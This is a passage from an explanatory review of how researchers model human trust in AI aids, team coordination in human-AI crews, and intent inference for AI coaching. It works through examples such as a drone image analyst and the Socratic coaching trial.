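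A trust rating of 0.71 also doesn't necessarily mean that the person expects the AI to be right 71% of the time. Guo and Yang's participants answered separate questions about the drones' reliability and their own trust. A monitor that subtracts 0.60 from 0.71 treats the trust rating as an expected accuracy.

### Hidden Markov models of accepting advice

Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, predicted whether people would accept an AI's recommendations without asking them about trust. They used a hidden Markov model, in which a person moves between a few unseen states and each state makes some actions more likely than others. They tried two to six states and chose three, which they labelled low, medium and high trust.

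The model has three parts. The first gives the probability of each starting state from the person's background and the first task. The second gives the probability of moving from state *j* to state *k*, and the third gives the probability of accepting the advice in state *k*. Both of these also depend on the current task and on what happened last time, meaning whether the person accepted the advice and whether it was right. Leaving those two conditions out of the notation, the standard update for the belief *b* in each state is

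$$b_t(k)\;\propto\;P(\text{action}_t\mid k)\,\sum_j P(j\to k)\,b_{t-1}(j)$$

The sum is the prediction step, and the factor in front of it is the correction. ∝ means the results are then scaled to add up to 1.

The data came from 245 online workers, who each guessed 20 times whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from an AI model that was right 15 times. They learned immediately whether each guess was right, and half of them faced a heavier penalty for mistakes. Li and colleagues fitted their model on four fifths of the participants and tested it on the rest. It predicted whether an individual would accept a piece of advice better than all its rivals, which included three general-purpose machine-learning methods and a model in which people weigh benefits against drawbacks. One rival, which used a fixed formula for trust, sometimes did as well at predicting the share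 of the whole group that accepted each piece of advice. It was significantly worse at predicting individuals' choices, so accuracy about a group may be a poor guide to how well a model predicts one person's reliance.

Removing the previous outcome from either the model's trust part or its decision part made predictions clearly worse, so that outcome seems to affect acceptance both directly and through trust. Trust changed less readily when mistakes had worse consequences.

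Some of the model's fitted values are surprising if its hidden states are levels of trust. Among people in the low state who had accepted the last advice, those given correct advice were 23 percentage points less likely to move up to the medium state than those given wrong advice. Li and colleagues named the states after fitting the model, based on how often people in each state accepted advice, and collected no trust ratings to check the names against. Participants also saw the advice before answering, so some of the answers counted as acceptance would have been the same without it. The model is good evidence that acceptance has a hidden cause that changes over time, but whether that cause is trust remains open.

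### Choosing a model

The Beta model needs the least data because it fits only four numbers per person and uses records from earlier users where a person's own data are missing. Cutting a new user's training ratings from 40 to 5 raised Guo and Yang's error only from 0.068 to 0.076. A colleague's experience with the aid may also help when an analyst has never used it. *TIP* (2023), a trust model for teams of several people and several robots, is inspired by online reputation systems, where a buyer learns about an unfamiliar seller from other buyers.

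OPTIMo is the better choice when people differ and act often enough to show how they differ. In Xu's data, trust ratings depended strongly on who the participant was and how often they took over, and only weakly on how often the robot failed. An earlier model of Xu's, which had no personal weights, was imprecise at predicting changes in trust for new people, with 95% of its errors expected to fall within ±0.37 on a scale from −1 to 1. Four of Guo and Yang's participants reported almost no trust throughout, while others' trust swung up and down. The Beta model also has personal weights, but it relies on counting successes, which can't explain those swings.

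A hidden Markov model suits an organisation that has large logs and doesn't want to use questionnaires. However, the model learns mostly from many people's combined data, and Li and colleagues leave fitting it to different types of people for future work.

The Beta model's estimates are clearly easier to explain to an operator, because the explanation can cite something the operator can check, such as "The aid was wrong on four of the last ten images." A statement like "You are probably in the medium state" is unclear and gives the operator nothing to check.

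The Beta model, the hidden Markov model and OPTIMo would all need changes to work for the analyst. The first two require outcomes immediately. OPTIMo requires a robot that can tell when it is failing, but an aid that misreads fog with confidence cannot detect its own error. Mixing in images with known answers, and giving the analyst quick feedback on them, would supply some of the missing outcomes.

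Recent work has questioned the assumptions behind these models more than it has replaced the models. A Markov model assumes that a person holds a definite judgement of the AI at every moment, even when nobody asks for it. *Modeling the quantum-like dynamics of human reliability ratings in Human-AI interactions* (2025) drops this assumption and uses the mathematics of quantum theory, without claiming that quantum physics operates in the brain. This allows for the possibility that asking for a judgement helps to form it. If this is right, a monitor that keeps asking the analyst for ratings partly produces the trust it records. The main difficulty for this approach so far is that ratings vary so much, both between people and within one person's session.

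Researchers still rarely model the uncertainty in their estimates of a person's state. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed 50 works and found that only 10 modelled uncertainty about the human side, mostly through coarse traits, self-reports or reliance. Only 11 of the 50 observed people for more than one episode, so there is little evidence on how trust develops over weeks of work.

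### The same behaviour at different levels of trust

People follow advice for reasons other than trust, such as overload, time pressure or self-doubt. The same behaviour can therefore fit several levels of trust, and logging more of it will not show which level the person has.

Two people who trust an aid equally can rely on it differently because they differ in self-confidence. Suppose two analysts both expect the aid to be right 71% of the time. One expects to be right 80% of the time alone, and so should override the aid when it disagrees with her. The other has slept badly and expects to be right only 65% of the time, so he should follow it.

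Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, give an invented example from air traffic control. An AI system recommends a landing order that the controller can't make sense of in the time available. The controller may ignore the recommendation or use it anyway. A log would record using it as reliance, but that would be a poor sign of trust. In Xu's experiment, when participants repeated the same scenarios, their trust ratings changed significantly but their takeover rate did not.

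One reply is to put the other causes into the model. OPTIMo already does this in a small way through the term *e*. For the participant described earlier, a change of target makes a takeover almost certain even at full trust, so the model doesn't read that takeover as distrust. Workload can enter as a second hidden state. Suppose the chance of adopting the aid's answer in a disagreement is as follows (invented rates again):

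| | Time to spare | Rushed |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | 90% | 90% |
| Low trust | 30% | 80% |

After the analyst adopts the aid's answer three times in a row, a monitor that assumes the analyst has time to spare puts the probability of high trust at 96%, as before. If the monitor's model includes the fact that the analyst is rushed, the estimate is 59%, barely above the initial 50%. If the workload is unknown and the model starts with a 50% probability that the analyst is rushed, the estimate is 73%.

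The second state makes the estimate less confident, as it should, because rushed behaviour reveals little about trust. To learn more, the monitor needs separate evidence of workload, such as queue length, or behaviour from calmer conditions. The unit could give the analyst extra time on a few randomly chosen images and see whether the analyst still adopts the AI's answers. The analyst's ratings of confidence in each answer would similarly provide separate evidence of self-confidence.

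Adding states to a model quickly increases the number of transition probabilities to estimate. A model with three levels of trust has 6 free transition probabilities. Combining these with three levels of workload gives nine states and 72 free probabilities, too many to estimate from 20 decisions per person. It also helps to check that a suspected cause matters before modelling it. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, for example, a 30-second time limit hardly changed how often people followed wrong advice.

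A more radical reply is to predict reliance directly, without modelling trust. If the monitor only has to predict whether the analyst is likely to accept a wrong answer in the next hour, it doesn't have to identify the cause. Larwood and colleagues suggest watching operators for unusual patterns of acceptance, which requires no theory of trust. But the objection still applies once the monitor has to intervene, because a rushed analyst needs fewer images and an over-trusting one needs to be told about the fog.

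### When an update changes the AI

Trust models also assume that the person is still using the same AI they learned about. A software update can suddenly make this assumption false, even if the new version is better.

Suppose the analyst has learned over several weeks to follow the aid in clear weather and to work alone in fog. On the divided shift from the first example, the analyst then gets 90 + 80 = 170 of 200 answers right. The supplier then releases a version trained on foggy images. Its accuracy rises from 60% to 90% in fog but falls from 90% to 75% in clear weather. Working alone, the aid would now get 165 answers right over the shift, up from 150.

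The analyst hasn't noticed the change and keeps the old habits. The team now gets 75 right in clear weather and 80 in fog, a total of 155. That is 15 fewer than before, even though the aid is better, because its new errors occur where the analyst had stopped checking. An analyst who knew about the change would reverse these habits, working alone in clear weather and following the aid in fog, and the team would get 170 right again.

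*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a trade-off between performance and compatibility. Compatibility is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Here the old aid was right on 150 images, and the new one is wrong on at least 15 of those, so compatibility is at most 90%. A supplier who reports only that overall accuracy rose from 75% to 82.5% leaves out information the analyst needs.

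After an update, the monitor's estimate of the aid's reliability should become uncertain again, because the old record describes software that the unit no longer runs. The monitor should keep its estimate of the analyst's trust unless the analyst knows about the update, because people who haven't heard of a change carry their old trust over to the new version. If the monitor resets both estimates when the analyst doesn't know, it will miss the over-reliance that follows.

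If the analyst does know, the monitor can keep the mean and reduce the evidence behind it, for example from 90 and 10 to 9 and 1. Ten images with six successes and four failures would then lower trust to 0.63, compared with 0.84 under the full record. How much a real announcement makes trust easier to change is an empirical question, and Guo and Yang list AI systems that change over time among the cases they have not yet applied their model to.

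## Modelling the coordination of a whole team

A model of the analyst's trust covers one person and one AI system. Many crews are larger, and the number of relationships grows faster than the number of members. Three members form six sender-receiver pairs, while eight form 56. Carter-Browne, Paletz and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No “AI” in Teams*, reserve the word "team" for three or more members, arguing that interaction changes qualitatively when a third joins. A crew can also fail when everyone's trust is well placed, for example because a correct message reaches the right person ten seconds late.

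One way to study such failures is to examine how team members communicate and coordinate. The theory of interactive team cognition, which Nancy Cooke, Jamie Gorman and others set out in 2013, treats this activity as the team's cognition. Research on shared mental models instead examines what each member knows and how much their knowledge overlaps. Suppose every member of a drone crew knows the flight plan, but the navigator sends the altitude limit after the aircraft has passed the target. A record of who contacted whom, and when, would show the delay, but a test of each member's knowledge would miss it.

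### From sensor readings to entropy

Layered dynamics is a method for turning such records into numbers. Gorman, Demir and colleagues (2019) applied it to all-human and human-AI crews in *Evaluating sociotechnical dynamics in a simulated remotely-piloted aircraft system*. Each crew had a pilot, a navigator and a photographer. The "layers" are groups of sensors, which here covered communication, the operators' controls and the aircraft.

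Once a second, the software converts each sensor reading into a symbol. A message channel is either on or off, and the aircraft's speed might be rising, falling, constant or in an alarm range. The combination of all the symbols at that second is the system state. In *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, Grimm, Gorman and colleagues (2023) used 39 sensors and conservatively estimated that there were about 275 billion possible states, though a crew enters only a tiny fraction of them. For the communication layer, they used only the times of the messages, not their content.

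The software then measures how varied the states are within a moving window, usually of one or two minutes. The measure is Shannon entropy,

$$H=-\sum_n p_n\log_2 p_n$$

where *pₙ* is the share of the window that the system spends in state *n*. If it spends half of the window in each of two states, each contributes 0.5 × 1, and the total is 1 bit.

| Activity in a 60-second window | Entropy |
|---|---|
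| One state throughout | 0 bits |
| One state for 45 seconds, three others for 5 seconds each | 1.21 bits |
| Two states for 30 seconds each | 1 bit |
| Four states for 15 seconds each | 2 bits |
| A new state every second | 5.91 bits |

Suppose the analyst now works with a drone pilot, who positions the camera, and a patrol commander, who acts on the reports. On a clear morning their radio may be silent for a whole minute, which gives an entropy of 0 bits. In a minute of fog, the analyst asks the pilot to fly lower, the pilot answers, and the analyst reports to the commander. Each message takes 15 seconds and the radio is silent for the other 15, so entropy rises to 2 bits. Researchers who use layered dynamics call such a rise reorganisation, because the team has left its earlier pattern.

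The window makes a change in the crew's state appear later and last longer in the entropy measure. If a crew switches instantly from one constant state to another, entropy over a 60-second window rises to 1 bit in the next 30 seconds, as the new state fills half of the window, and takes another 30 seconds to return to 0. With the 120-second window that Grimm and colleagues used, both times double. Recovery times are therefore comparable only between studies that use the same window length.

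### Influence

Entropy doesn't show which member's activity goes with the change. To find out, Cooke, Gorman and Liljenstolpe, in *An AI Manager System to Mitigate Coordination Challenges for Distributed Human-Machine Teaming*, calculate what they call influence. They define it as the capacity of one part of the system to change the system's patterns, and they measure it as average mutual information. The standard formula is

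$$I(X;S)=\sum_{x,s}p(x,s)\log_2\frac{p(x,s)}{p(x)\,p(s)}$$

Here *x* is the state of one part, such as the pilot's channel, and *s* is the state of the whole system. The result is how many bits of uncertainty about the whole system disappear once we know the state of the part. In the foggy minute, knowing only whether the pilot is talking removes 0.81 of the 2 bits.

The name "influence" overstates what this quantity measures. Mutual information is symmetric, so it can't show whether the pilot's words prompted the others or the others prompted the pilot. A more basic problem arises if *x* and *s* come from the same second, because the system state already includes the pilot's channel and the formula returns only that channel's entropy. A pilot who talked for 15 seconds while everyone ignored him would also score 0.81. Comparing his activity with what the *others* do a few seconds later would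 come closer to measuring influence, although fog could still cause both.

### The AI Manager System trial

Cooke and colleagues developed these measures for an AI Manager System, software intended to monitor a large network of people and machines, locate disturbances and recommend remedies. Their paper, in the proceedings of a NATO meeting, addresses military operations across air, land, sea and space. For example, if an enemy jammed a crew's radio network, the system would recommend an alternative network.

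In the trial, held in 2021 and 2022, eight people acted out a scripted, fictional space mission. They played roles at mission control, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the International Space Station and the Moon, and as controllers of orbiters and a Mars rover. The scenario drew on interviews with nine specialists, three of them astronauts. It included perturbations, or disruptive events: an asteroid strike on the lunar colony, an untrustworthy robot played by a person, a spacewalker adrift from the station, and a sudden order to collect a fictional energy source.

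A radio system logged who spoke to whom. Wearable sensors recorded the heart rate variability of the spacewalker and the person on the Moon, and other systems tracked the vehicles. The researchers aligned these data at one reading per second, which gave 1,800 readings for a half-hour run, and calculated entropy over a 60-second window. After each perturbation, they measured how long entropy took to first pass a 99% cutoff (onset), to peak, and to return to a normal level (recovery).

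In one run, the cast responded promptly to the perturbations. In another, they delayed responding or temporarily ignored the perturbations and carried on with their routine. Entropy in the radio layer went through onset, peak and recovery faster in the first run.

This tests the measure more than the idea behind it, because the slow responses were scripted. The result shows that a planned delay is still visible after the software converts the conversation into symbols and entropy. It doesn't show that the measure would detect an unplanned delay, or distinguish a harmful delay from a sensible decision to finish one job before starting another. The comparison also uses only one run with prompt responses and one with slow responses, so we can't tell how much two runs of the same kind would differ.

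The influence scores are harder to interpret. In each run, the busiest channel also had the highest score, but further down, the rankings by influence and by number of calls differed. In the prompt run, the channel from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory to the Mars orbiter ranked eighth for influence but was not among the ten busiest. That channel may have mattered despite carrying few calls, or its calls may have been long.

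The trial included no intervention. Cooke and colleagues want the finished system to match a disturbance with earlier ones and to use a language model to discuss possible remedies with a person. They acknowledge that scripted runs produce too little data for machine learning, and that turning the measures into useful advice has so far needed a different solution in each setting.

### Teams without a script

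Grimm and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because their teams had to solve the problems themselves. In the first of two experiments, 22 pairs of participants acted as navigator and photographer for a simulated drone over ten 40-minute missions. They believed the pilot was an AI agent, but it was a trained experimenter imitating one, which allowed the researchers to stage failures precisely. In some, a screen stopped showing altitude and airspeed. In others, the supposed agent misunderstood a message or flew off before the photographer had a good picture.

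In both experiments, entropy was higher during failures than in routine flight, and the timing of reorganisation correlated with how efficiently teams photographed their targets. The timing correlated less consistently with the overall mission score and with whether a team overcame the failure. The first experiment tested 192 correlations, of which about ten would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, so the agreement between the two experiments is stronger evidence than any single correlation.

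Grimm and colleagues also compared the timing with a resilience score, calculated as a team's efficiency on the target after a failure minus its efficiency on the target during the failure. A team that goes from 400 to 900 points scores 500, while teams that stay at 900 or at 300 both score 0. The researchers therefore didn't predict whether fast reorganisation would correlate with high or low scores, and a correlation in either direction needs interpretation.

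Their cutoff would not work in a live monitor. They set it separately for each failure from that failure's entropy readings, so that every failure had a measurable onset, peak and recovery. This is reasonable for ranking teams afterwards, but during a failure the necessary readings wouldn't be available yet, and the same rule would probably find an "onset" in an uneventful ten minutes. A live alarm would need a cutoff based on normal operation.

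Adding layers also provides less new evidence than it would if the layers were independent. *Exploring Dynamic Influences on Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2024) tried to predict trust from the entropy of a drone system's layers and found possible predictors. However, some layers were so closely correlated that the researchers had to combine them.

### Too rigid or too loose

Entropy does not depend on the order of a team's states. A team that alternates between two states, A B A B A B, has the same entropy as one that goes A A B A B B, although only the first follows a routine. Recurrence analysis can distinguish them. It uses a grid with time along both axes and a mark wherever the team was in the same state at both times. When a sequence repeats, the marks form a diagonal line. *Assessing Team Effectiveness by How Players Structure Their Search* describes recurrence methods as measuring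 how strongly members are coupled, and entropy as a way to identify difficult moments.

The main recurrence measure in this research is determinism, the share of marks that lie on diagonal lines:

$$DET=\frac{\sum_{l\ge l_{\min}} l\,P(l)}{\sum_{l\ge 1} l\,P(l)}$$

*P(l)* is the number of diagonal lines of length *l*, and *l*ₘᵢₙ is the shortest length that counts as a line, which we set to 2 here. If we leave out each moment's match with itself and count each pair once, the sequence A B A B A B has six marks, all on lines, so its determinism is 100%. A A B A B B also has six marks, but only two form a line, so its determinism is 33%.

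*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) summarises three experiments with the same simulated drone task. It uses a joint form of the analysis, which marks only the times when all three members' message patterns recur together.

In the first experiment, every pilot was a human participant, but some navigators and photographers were told that their pilot was synthetic. Those teams planned less, photographed targets less efficiently and communicated more predictably. In two example teams, determinism, a measure of this predictability, was 77.6% with the supposedly synthetic pilot and 46% in the other team. Believing that a teammate was a machine was apparently enough to make coordination more rigid.

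In the second experiment, ten teams had an actual synthetic pilot built with ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thought. Another ten had a participant as pilot, and ten more had a trained researcher.

| Pilot | Coordination | Determinism in an example team | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Rigid | 52% | Least efficient at targets |
| Participant | Unstable | 34% | Same mission score as synthetic, more efficient at targets |
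| Trained researcher | In between | 47% | Best on both |

A rigid team repeats its routine after the situation has changed. The synthetic pilot knew what information it needed but didn't anticipate what the others needed, so its teams relied more on asking for information than on volunteering it. Some of their regularity came from all three members being silent at the same time. A loose team may adapt more easily, but its members can't predict when a message will come, so they can't prepare for it. Demir and colleagues call a team between the two metastable, meaning that it has a routine but can depart from it.

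This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. The trained researcher also knew the task well and volunteered information at the right time, which would help a team at any level of determinism. There is also no universally good level of determinism, since the example teams with ordinary human pilots scored 46% in one experiment and 34% in the other.

The third experiment, whose design matches Grimm and colleagues' first, is another reason not to read much into the determinism percentage. In the last mission, a team with determinism of 48% overcame all three kinds of failure (a faulty display, a faulty AI pilot and a cyberattack), while a team with 54% overcame only the display failure. The message log is more informative than this small gap: the weaker team's navigator sent nothing while the AI pilot was failing. Over the ten missions, teams overcame more display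 failures but fewer AI pilot failures.

*Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a scoping review, suggests that human-AI teams may have a structural rigidity that all-human teams lack. It draws on the same drone research, in which the synthetic pilot had very limited language. The rigidity may be specific to that pilot, so it would be a mistake to assume that teams working with current language models share it.

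### ANCHOR: a team that returns to rest

Two models from 2026 are designed to forecast a team's behaviour. *ANCHOR* (Romero, 2026) compares a team to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back towards the bottom after a disturbance pushes it up the side. The data came from 17 all-human teams of four, who wore mixed-reality headsets while sorting 28 images by emotion.

Every 16 seconds, the software summarises the previous 32 seconds in 20 numbers. They cover how much each member spoke, how long each pair looked at the same image or stood close together, and four properties of the whole team, such as how evenly its members shared the talking. The resting point *q*\* is a weighted average of the team's last 80 seconds or so, its session so far and the behaviour of other teams. If nothing pushes the team, the forecast *h* steps ahead is

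$$\hat q_{k+h}=q^*+C^h(q_k-q^*)$$

where *qₖ* is the team's present state and *C* determines how much of the deviation from rest survives each 16-second step. In 137 cases where one member suddenly spoke far more than usual, that member's share of the time fell from 46% to 27% within 32 seconds. ANCHOR had forecast 30%.

The model's accuracy falls quickly as it predicts further ahead. Romero scales the error so that 1 equals the natural variation in the data. For individuals and pairs, the error averaged 0.76 over the first 48 seconds and 1.08 over the full 256 seconds. For team-level quantities, it averaged 0.71 and 1.00 over the same periods. The model was reliably more accurate than assuming the team would behave like an average team over the first 96 seconds for individuals and pairs, and over the first 80 seconds for team-level quantities.

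Romero also tested whether the forecasts could predict "breakdowns" before they began. The table gives the chance that the model rates a random moment before a breakdown as riskier than a random moment without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figures in brackets come from a simpler model that predicts only the resting point.

| Breakdown | 32 seconds ahead | 64 seconds ahead | 96 seconds ahead |
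|---|---|---|---|
| One member dominates the talking | 0.83 (0.83) | 0.80 (0.79) | 0.78 (0.78) |
| Members stop looking at the same images | 0.75 (0.74) | 0.70 (0.70) | 0.62 (0.61) |
| Members stand apart | 0.67 (0.64) | 0.63 (0.60) | 0.61 (0.58) |

The near-ties suggest that most of the warning comes from knowing how a team usually behaves, and that modelling how its behaviour changes adds little. A team whose normal conversation is already lopsided is the most likely to cross the threshold. The model's "port-Hamiltonian" structure, which tracks how energy enters and leaves a system, is also little more accurate than simply letting each behaviour fade at its own rate. However, it mathematically guarantees that forecasts stay within bounds, which a system that acts on its own forecasts would need.

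ANCHOR provides much weaker evidence that prompts help. The recorded sessions contained no prompts, so Romero simulated them and assumed how strongly a team would respond, which nobody has yet measured in a real team. Under one assumption, prompts timed by the model removed 2.2 times as much breakdown time per prompt as prompts on a fixed schedule. The model-timed prompts were the most efficient option in all six settings when ANCHOR itself simulated the team, but in only two of six when an independently fitted model did.

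### TRIBE: predicting performance from talk

*TRIBE* uses the words that team members say. Its main data are 222 transcripts from 111 three-person teams rescuing victims in a version of the video game *Minecraft*. A topic model, which finds words that tend to occur together, described each transcript as a mixture of 12 topics. A clustering algorithm then sorted the transcripts into eight groups. The average score was 635 in the best group and 421 in the worst, and group membership accounted for 18.5% of the variation in scores. With other algorithms, this rose to 25.4%.

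From the first 10% of a transcript, the method identified the team's final group 47% of the time, compared with 15.8% for always guessing the largest group. Accuracy was 76% after 30% of the transcript and 90% after half. But the group is a limited guide to a team's score, because it explains less than a fifth of the variation in scores. The final group is also determined from the whole transcript, including the part used for the prediction, so some of the agreement comes from this overlap.

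The scores may also partly reflect whether a team has done the task before. Each team played twice, and second attempts made up 86% of the best group but only 16% of the second-worst.

Talk reveals more in some tasks than in others. Groups accounted for 44.3% of the variation in a bomb-disposal game in which teams could talk only while planning, but 14.8% in a logic puzzle with one right answer. In a survival exercise with only 28 discussions, they accounted for 28.6%, which was not statistically significant.

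*TRIBE* also compares teams that had one of six AI advisers, a human adviser or none. Teams without an adviser were the fastest to move from the worst group to the best, taking an average of 8.1 steps, each a tenth of the session. *TRIBE* attributes this to those teams being stronger to begin with. That doesn't follow, because *TRIBE* judges the teams' strength from transcripts of the same sessions, in which the advisers were already intervening, so a weak team would look the same as one that had received unhelpful advice.

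### When to model the team

Team-level measures suit tasks in which three or more members exchange frequent, time-stamped messages and success depends on timing. They can be calculated during the shift without trust ratings or correct answers, and they can detect a fault that starts in a machine or a radio link and spreads through the crew. For one person deciding whether to accept advice, models of trust and reliance are better. If the analyst accepts the aid's answers in fog without comment, there may be no radio messages, just as on a clear morning, and entropy would stay at 0 bits however far accuracy fell.

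Even in a suitable task, a change in pattern is neither good nor bad in itself, and a lack of change is as ambiguous as a crew's silence. Grimm and colleagues expected entropy to rise during failures because a crew needs a wider range of responses when its routine stops working. A monitor that treated every rise as a fault and prompted the crew to return to its routine could interrupt the recovery.

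ANCHOR's "breakdowns" have the same difficulty. Romero defines them as values in the lowest quarter of those from the training teams, regardless of how well anyone sorted the images, and one member may dominate because that member knows the answer. *TRIBE* does assign a value to each pattern, but only by using past scores on the same task. When its researchers had Llama 3.3, an open language model from 2024, label the groups without their scores, it labelled the worst one "Good Communication".

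In the foggy minute, when entropy is 2 bits, the analyst and the pilot may be arranging the lower pass that will reveal a vehicle or arguing about which road the camera is showing. To tell these apart, the monitor needs the content of their messages, a separate measure of accuracy, or an estimate of what each is trying to do.

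## Inferring what team members intend and where their plans conflict

Heavy radio traffic can mean that a crew is solving a problem or that its members are working at cross purposes. The difference depends largely on each member's intent, meaning the sub-task they are pursuing. People seldom announce their intent, so a monitor has to infer it from what they do.

The analyst's detection aid doesn't make plans, so suppose that an AI pilot now flies the drone. In fog, the drone has to fly low along either the north or the south road, and the analyst has to follow the same road on a map to make sense of the images. If the pilot and the analyst choose different roads, most of the images are useless.

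### From actions to a likely intent

The monitor can read the AI pilot's target, the south road, from its flight plan. It can infer the analyst's intent only from the map sections the analyst opens. Suppose that an analyst following the north road opens a northern section 80% of the time, and one following the south road does so 30% of the time. A policy is a set of probabilities like these, which describes what a person with a particular intent does in each situation. Suppose also that the analyst has a 10% chance of switching roads between one map section and the next.

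The monitor starts with a 50% belief in each road.

| Analyst opens | Belief in "north" before | Belief in "north" after |
|---|---|---|
| A northern section | 50% | 73% |
| A second northern section | 68% | 85% |
| A third northern section | 78% | 90% |

The belief drops slightly between rows because the analyst may have switched. This is the same filtering that trust models use, with intent as the hidden state:

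$$b_{t+1}(x')\;\propto\;\sum_x P(x'\mid x,a,s')\,P(a\mid s,x)\,b_t(x)$$

Here *b(x)* is the belief in intent *x*, *s* is the state of the task, *a* is the person's action and *s′* is the next state. The policy *P(a | s, x)* corrects the belief, and the first factor allows for a change of intent.

### Learning a policy for each intent

Few experts could write down these probabilities for every situation. *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning of Team Policies from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2022) introduced the Bayesian Team Imitation Learner (BTIL), an algorithm that learns them from recordings of teams at work. Some of the recordings must be labelled with the members' intents. BTIL also needs a model of the task that specifies the possible states, each member's actions, how actions change the state, and the payoff the team shares.

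When every step is labelled with an intent, BTIL learns mostly by counting. If an analyst opened a northern section in 16 of 20 steps labelled "north", the estimated probability of doing so with that intent is about 80%, adjusted slightly for the algorithm's prior assumptions. If some labels are missing, BTIL uses its current policies to estimate how probable each intent was in the unlabelled recordings, then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the policies. It repeats both calculations until the results stop changing.

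BTIL can learn from recordings of teams that didn't work well together. In Seo and Unhelkar's example, Alice and a robot called Rob must lift each box together, but Alice walks to one box while Rob goes to another. An algorithm that treated the recording as good teamwork would learn that splitting up is the right way to move boxes. BTIL instead learns how Alice behaves when she wants a particular box, which is useful even if she has picked the wrong one.

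### When a conflict is worth a message

Team members can have different intents without being in conflict. *Automated Task-Time Interventions to Improve Teamwork using Imitation Learning* (Seo, Han and Unhelkar, 2023) includes a simulated task in which a police officer and a firefighter rescue people from a flood. Either can clear the campsite alone, so it makes sense for the other to work elsewhere. Repairing a bridge takes both, so they waste time if only one goes there.

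Their framework, called TIC, therefore judges a combination of intents by its expected return. This is the total payoff the team would collect from now on if its members behaved as the learned model predicts. In 2025, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic*, built an AI coach that combines BTIL and TIC and tested it with people. The coach intervenes when

$$g(x^*\mid s)-g(\hat x\mid s)>c+\delta$$

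The term *g(x̂ | s)* is the expected return under the intents the coach has inferred, and *g(x\* | s)* is the return under the best available combination of intents. The cost of an intervention is *c*, and *δ* is a margin that prevents interruptions for small gains.

For the drone, let the return be the number of usable images in the next half hour. Suppose the model predicts 12 if both members take the south road, 10 if both take the north road and 4 if they split up. A split still yields some images because one member will probably notice and change course. Socratic's settings for its box-moving task were *c* = 1 and *δ* = 5, so the gain from alignment must exceed *c* + *δ* = 6. Here the gain is 12 − 4 = 8, so the monitor tells the analyst to take the south road. If the fog thinned and a divided pair could get 7 usable images, the gain would be 5 and the monitor would send no message.

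This rule uses only the most likely intent and not its probability. It would send the message after the first northern map section, when there is still a 27% chance that the analyst is on the south road. A variant of TIC waits until the belief passes a confidence threshold. With a threshold of 80%, it would wait for the second section. Waiting makes sense when a needless message wastes a lot of time, but here it takes the time of one image, while a split loses the team eight images over the half hour.

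The monitor also has to account for the effect of its own message. Socratic assumes that a person accepts a recommendation 90% of the time. If Socratic sends the message after the first section, its estimated probability that the analyst is on the south road rises from 27% to 93%, and the analyst's next actions then raise or lower it.

Seo and colleagues first tested TIC on four tasks in which every team member was a software agent. After learning from 500 recordings with 30% of the intents labelled, TIC improved the teams' results on all four tasks, given a suitable margin. Its inferences were right over 80% of the time in the box-moving and flood tasks, but only about 60% in the other two. Seo and colleagues suggest that those two had too little data. One had about 135,000 possible states, and runs in the other lasted only 15 steps. No intervention strategy they compared was best in every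 case, so they recommend choosing one by simulating the team.

The simulated members were easier to help than people would be, because they accepted every recommendation and changed their intents according to rules the researchers had written.

### The Socratic trial

To collect training data for Socratic, Seo and colleagues recorded 40 people playing each of two games four times with a robot partner, which gave 160 runs of each game. As they played, participants labelled their intentions by clicking on the place they were heading for, and the software prompted them if they went five steps without doing so. Afterwards they watched a replay and corrected any mistakes. The researchers trained the model on 30% of these labels.

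To check the model, the researchers gave it one intent at a time and simulated 1,000 attempts at each. The model completed the intended sub-task within 20 steps in 79% of attempts in the box-moving game and 58% in the flood game. The rate was 99.6% for taking a box to the truck but only 38.2% for reaching the campsite. In most failed attempts, the model completed no sub-task. The check shows that the learned policies usually pursue the intent they are given, but it doesn't test whether Socratic infers a real person's intent correctly.

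The randomised trial used new participants, 30 with the coach and 30 without. Each again had a robot partner. In the box-moving game, the pair had 150 steps to carry three heavy boxes to a truck, and the score was the number of steps left over. In the flood game, they had 30 steps to rescue seven people. Participants saw only part of the map and could not communicate with the robot. When Socratic intervened, the game paused and a destination appeared with a red circle around it. Participants had to click "Confirm" to continue but could ignore the advice.

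| | With coach: mean (SD) | Without coach: mean (SD) | Effect size | Average interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box-moving score | 90.8 (8.4) | 78.6 (21.7) | 0.74 | 3.9 |
| People rescued | 6.1 (1.5) | 5.3 (1.7) | 0.50 | 2.3 |

The effect size is the difference between the means divided by the pooled standard deviation (SD), which measures how much the scores varied. For the box-moving game, the pooled SD is √((8.4² + 21.7²)/2) = 16.5, and 12.2/16.5 = 0.74. By the usual conventions, effects of 0.5 and 0.74 are medium to fairly large. Coached pairs needed about 59 steps in the box-moving game and the others about 71, and these scores already include a deduction of one step per intervention.

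Results varied less among coached pairs, which suggests that the coach mainly prevented very bad runs, such as those where the person and the robot kept going to different boxes.

The evidence is stronger for the box-moving game than for the flood game. Each person played three test runs of each game, and the significance levels that Seo and colleagues report (p < 0.001 and p < 0.01) are consistent with a calculation that treats all 90 runs in a group as independent. But runs by the same person tend to resemble each other. If they were so alike that each person counted only once, the flood result would have a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, while the box-moving result would still be significant. The true p-values lie somewhere between those from the two calculations.

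Participants also liked the coach more in the box-moving game (3.81 out of 5) than in the flood game (3.28). One participant complained that a suggestion came too late and wasted a few moves.

### A coach with a better view

Socratic had access to the whole map, while participants could see the robot only when it was nearby or, in the flood game, at a landmark. A message such as "go to the left-hand box" could therefore help by revealing where the robot was heading, by supplying a better plan than the participant had, or by arriving when the participant's and robot's plans diverged. Only the last of these depends on inferring intent. The uncoached group received no information or advice, so the trial can't show how much each contributed.

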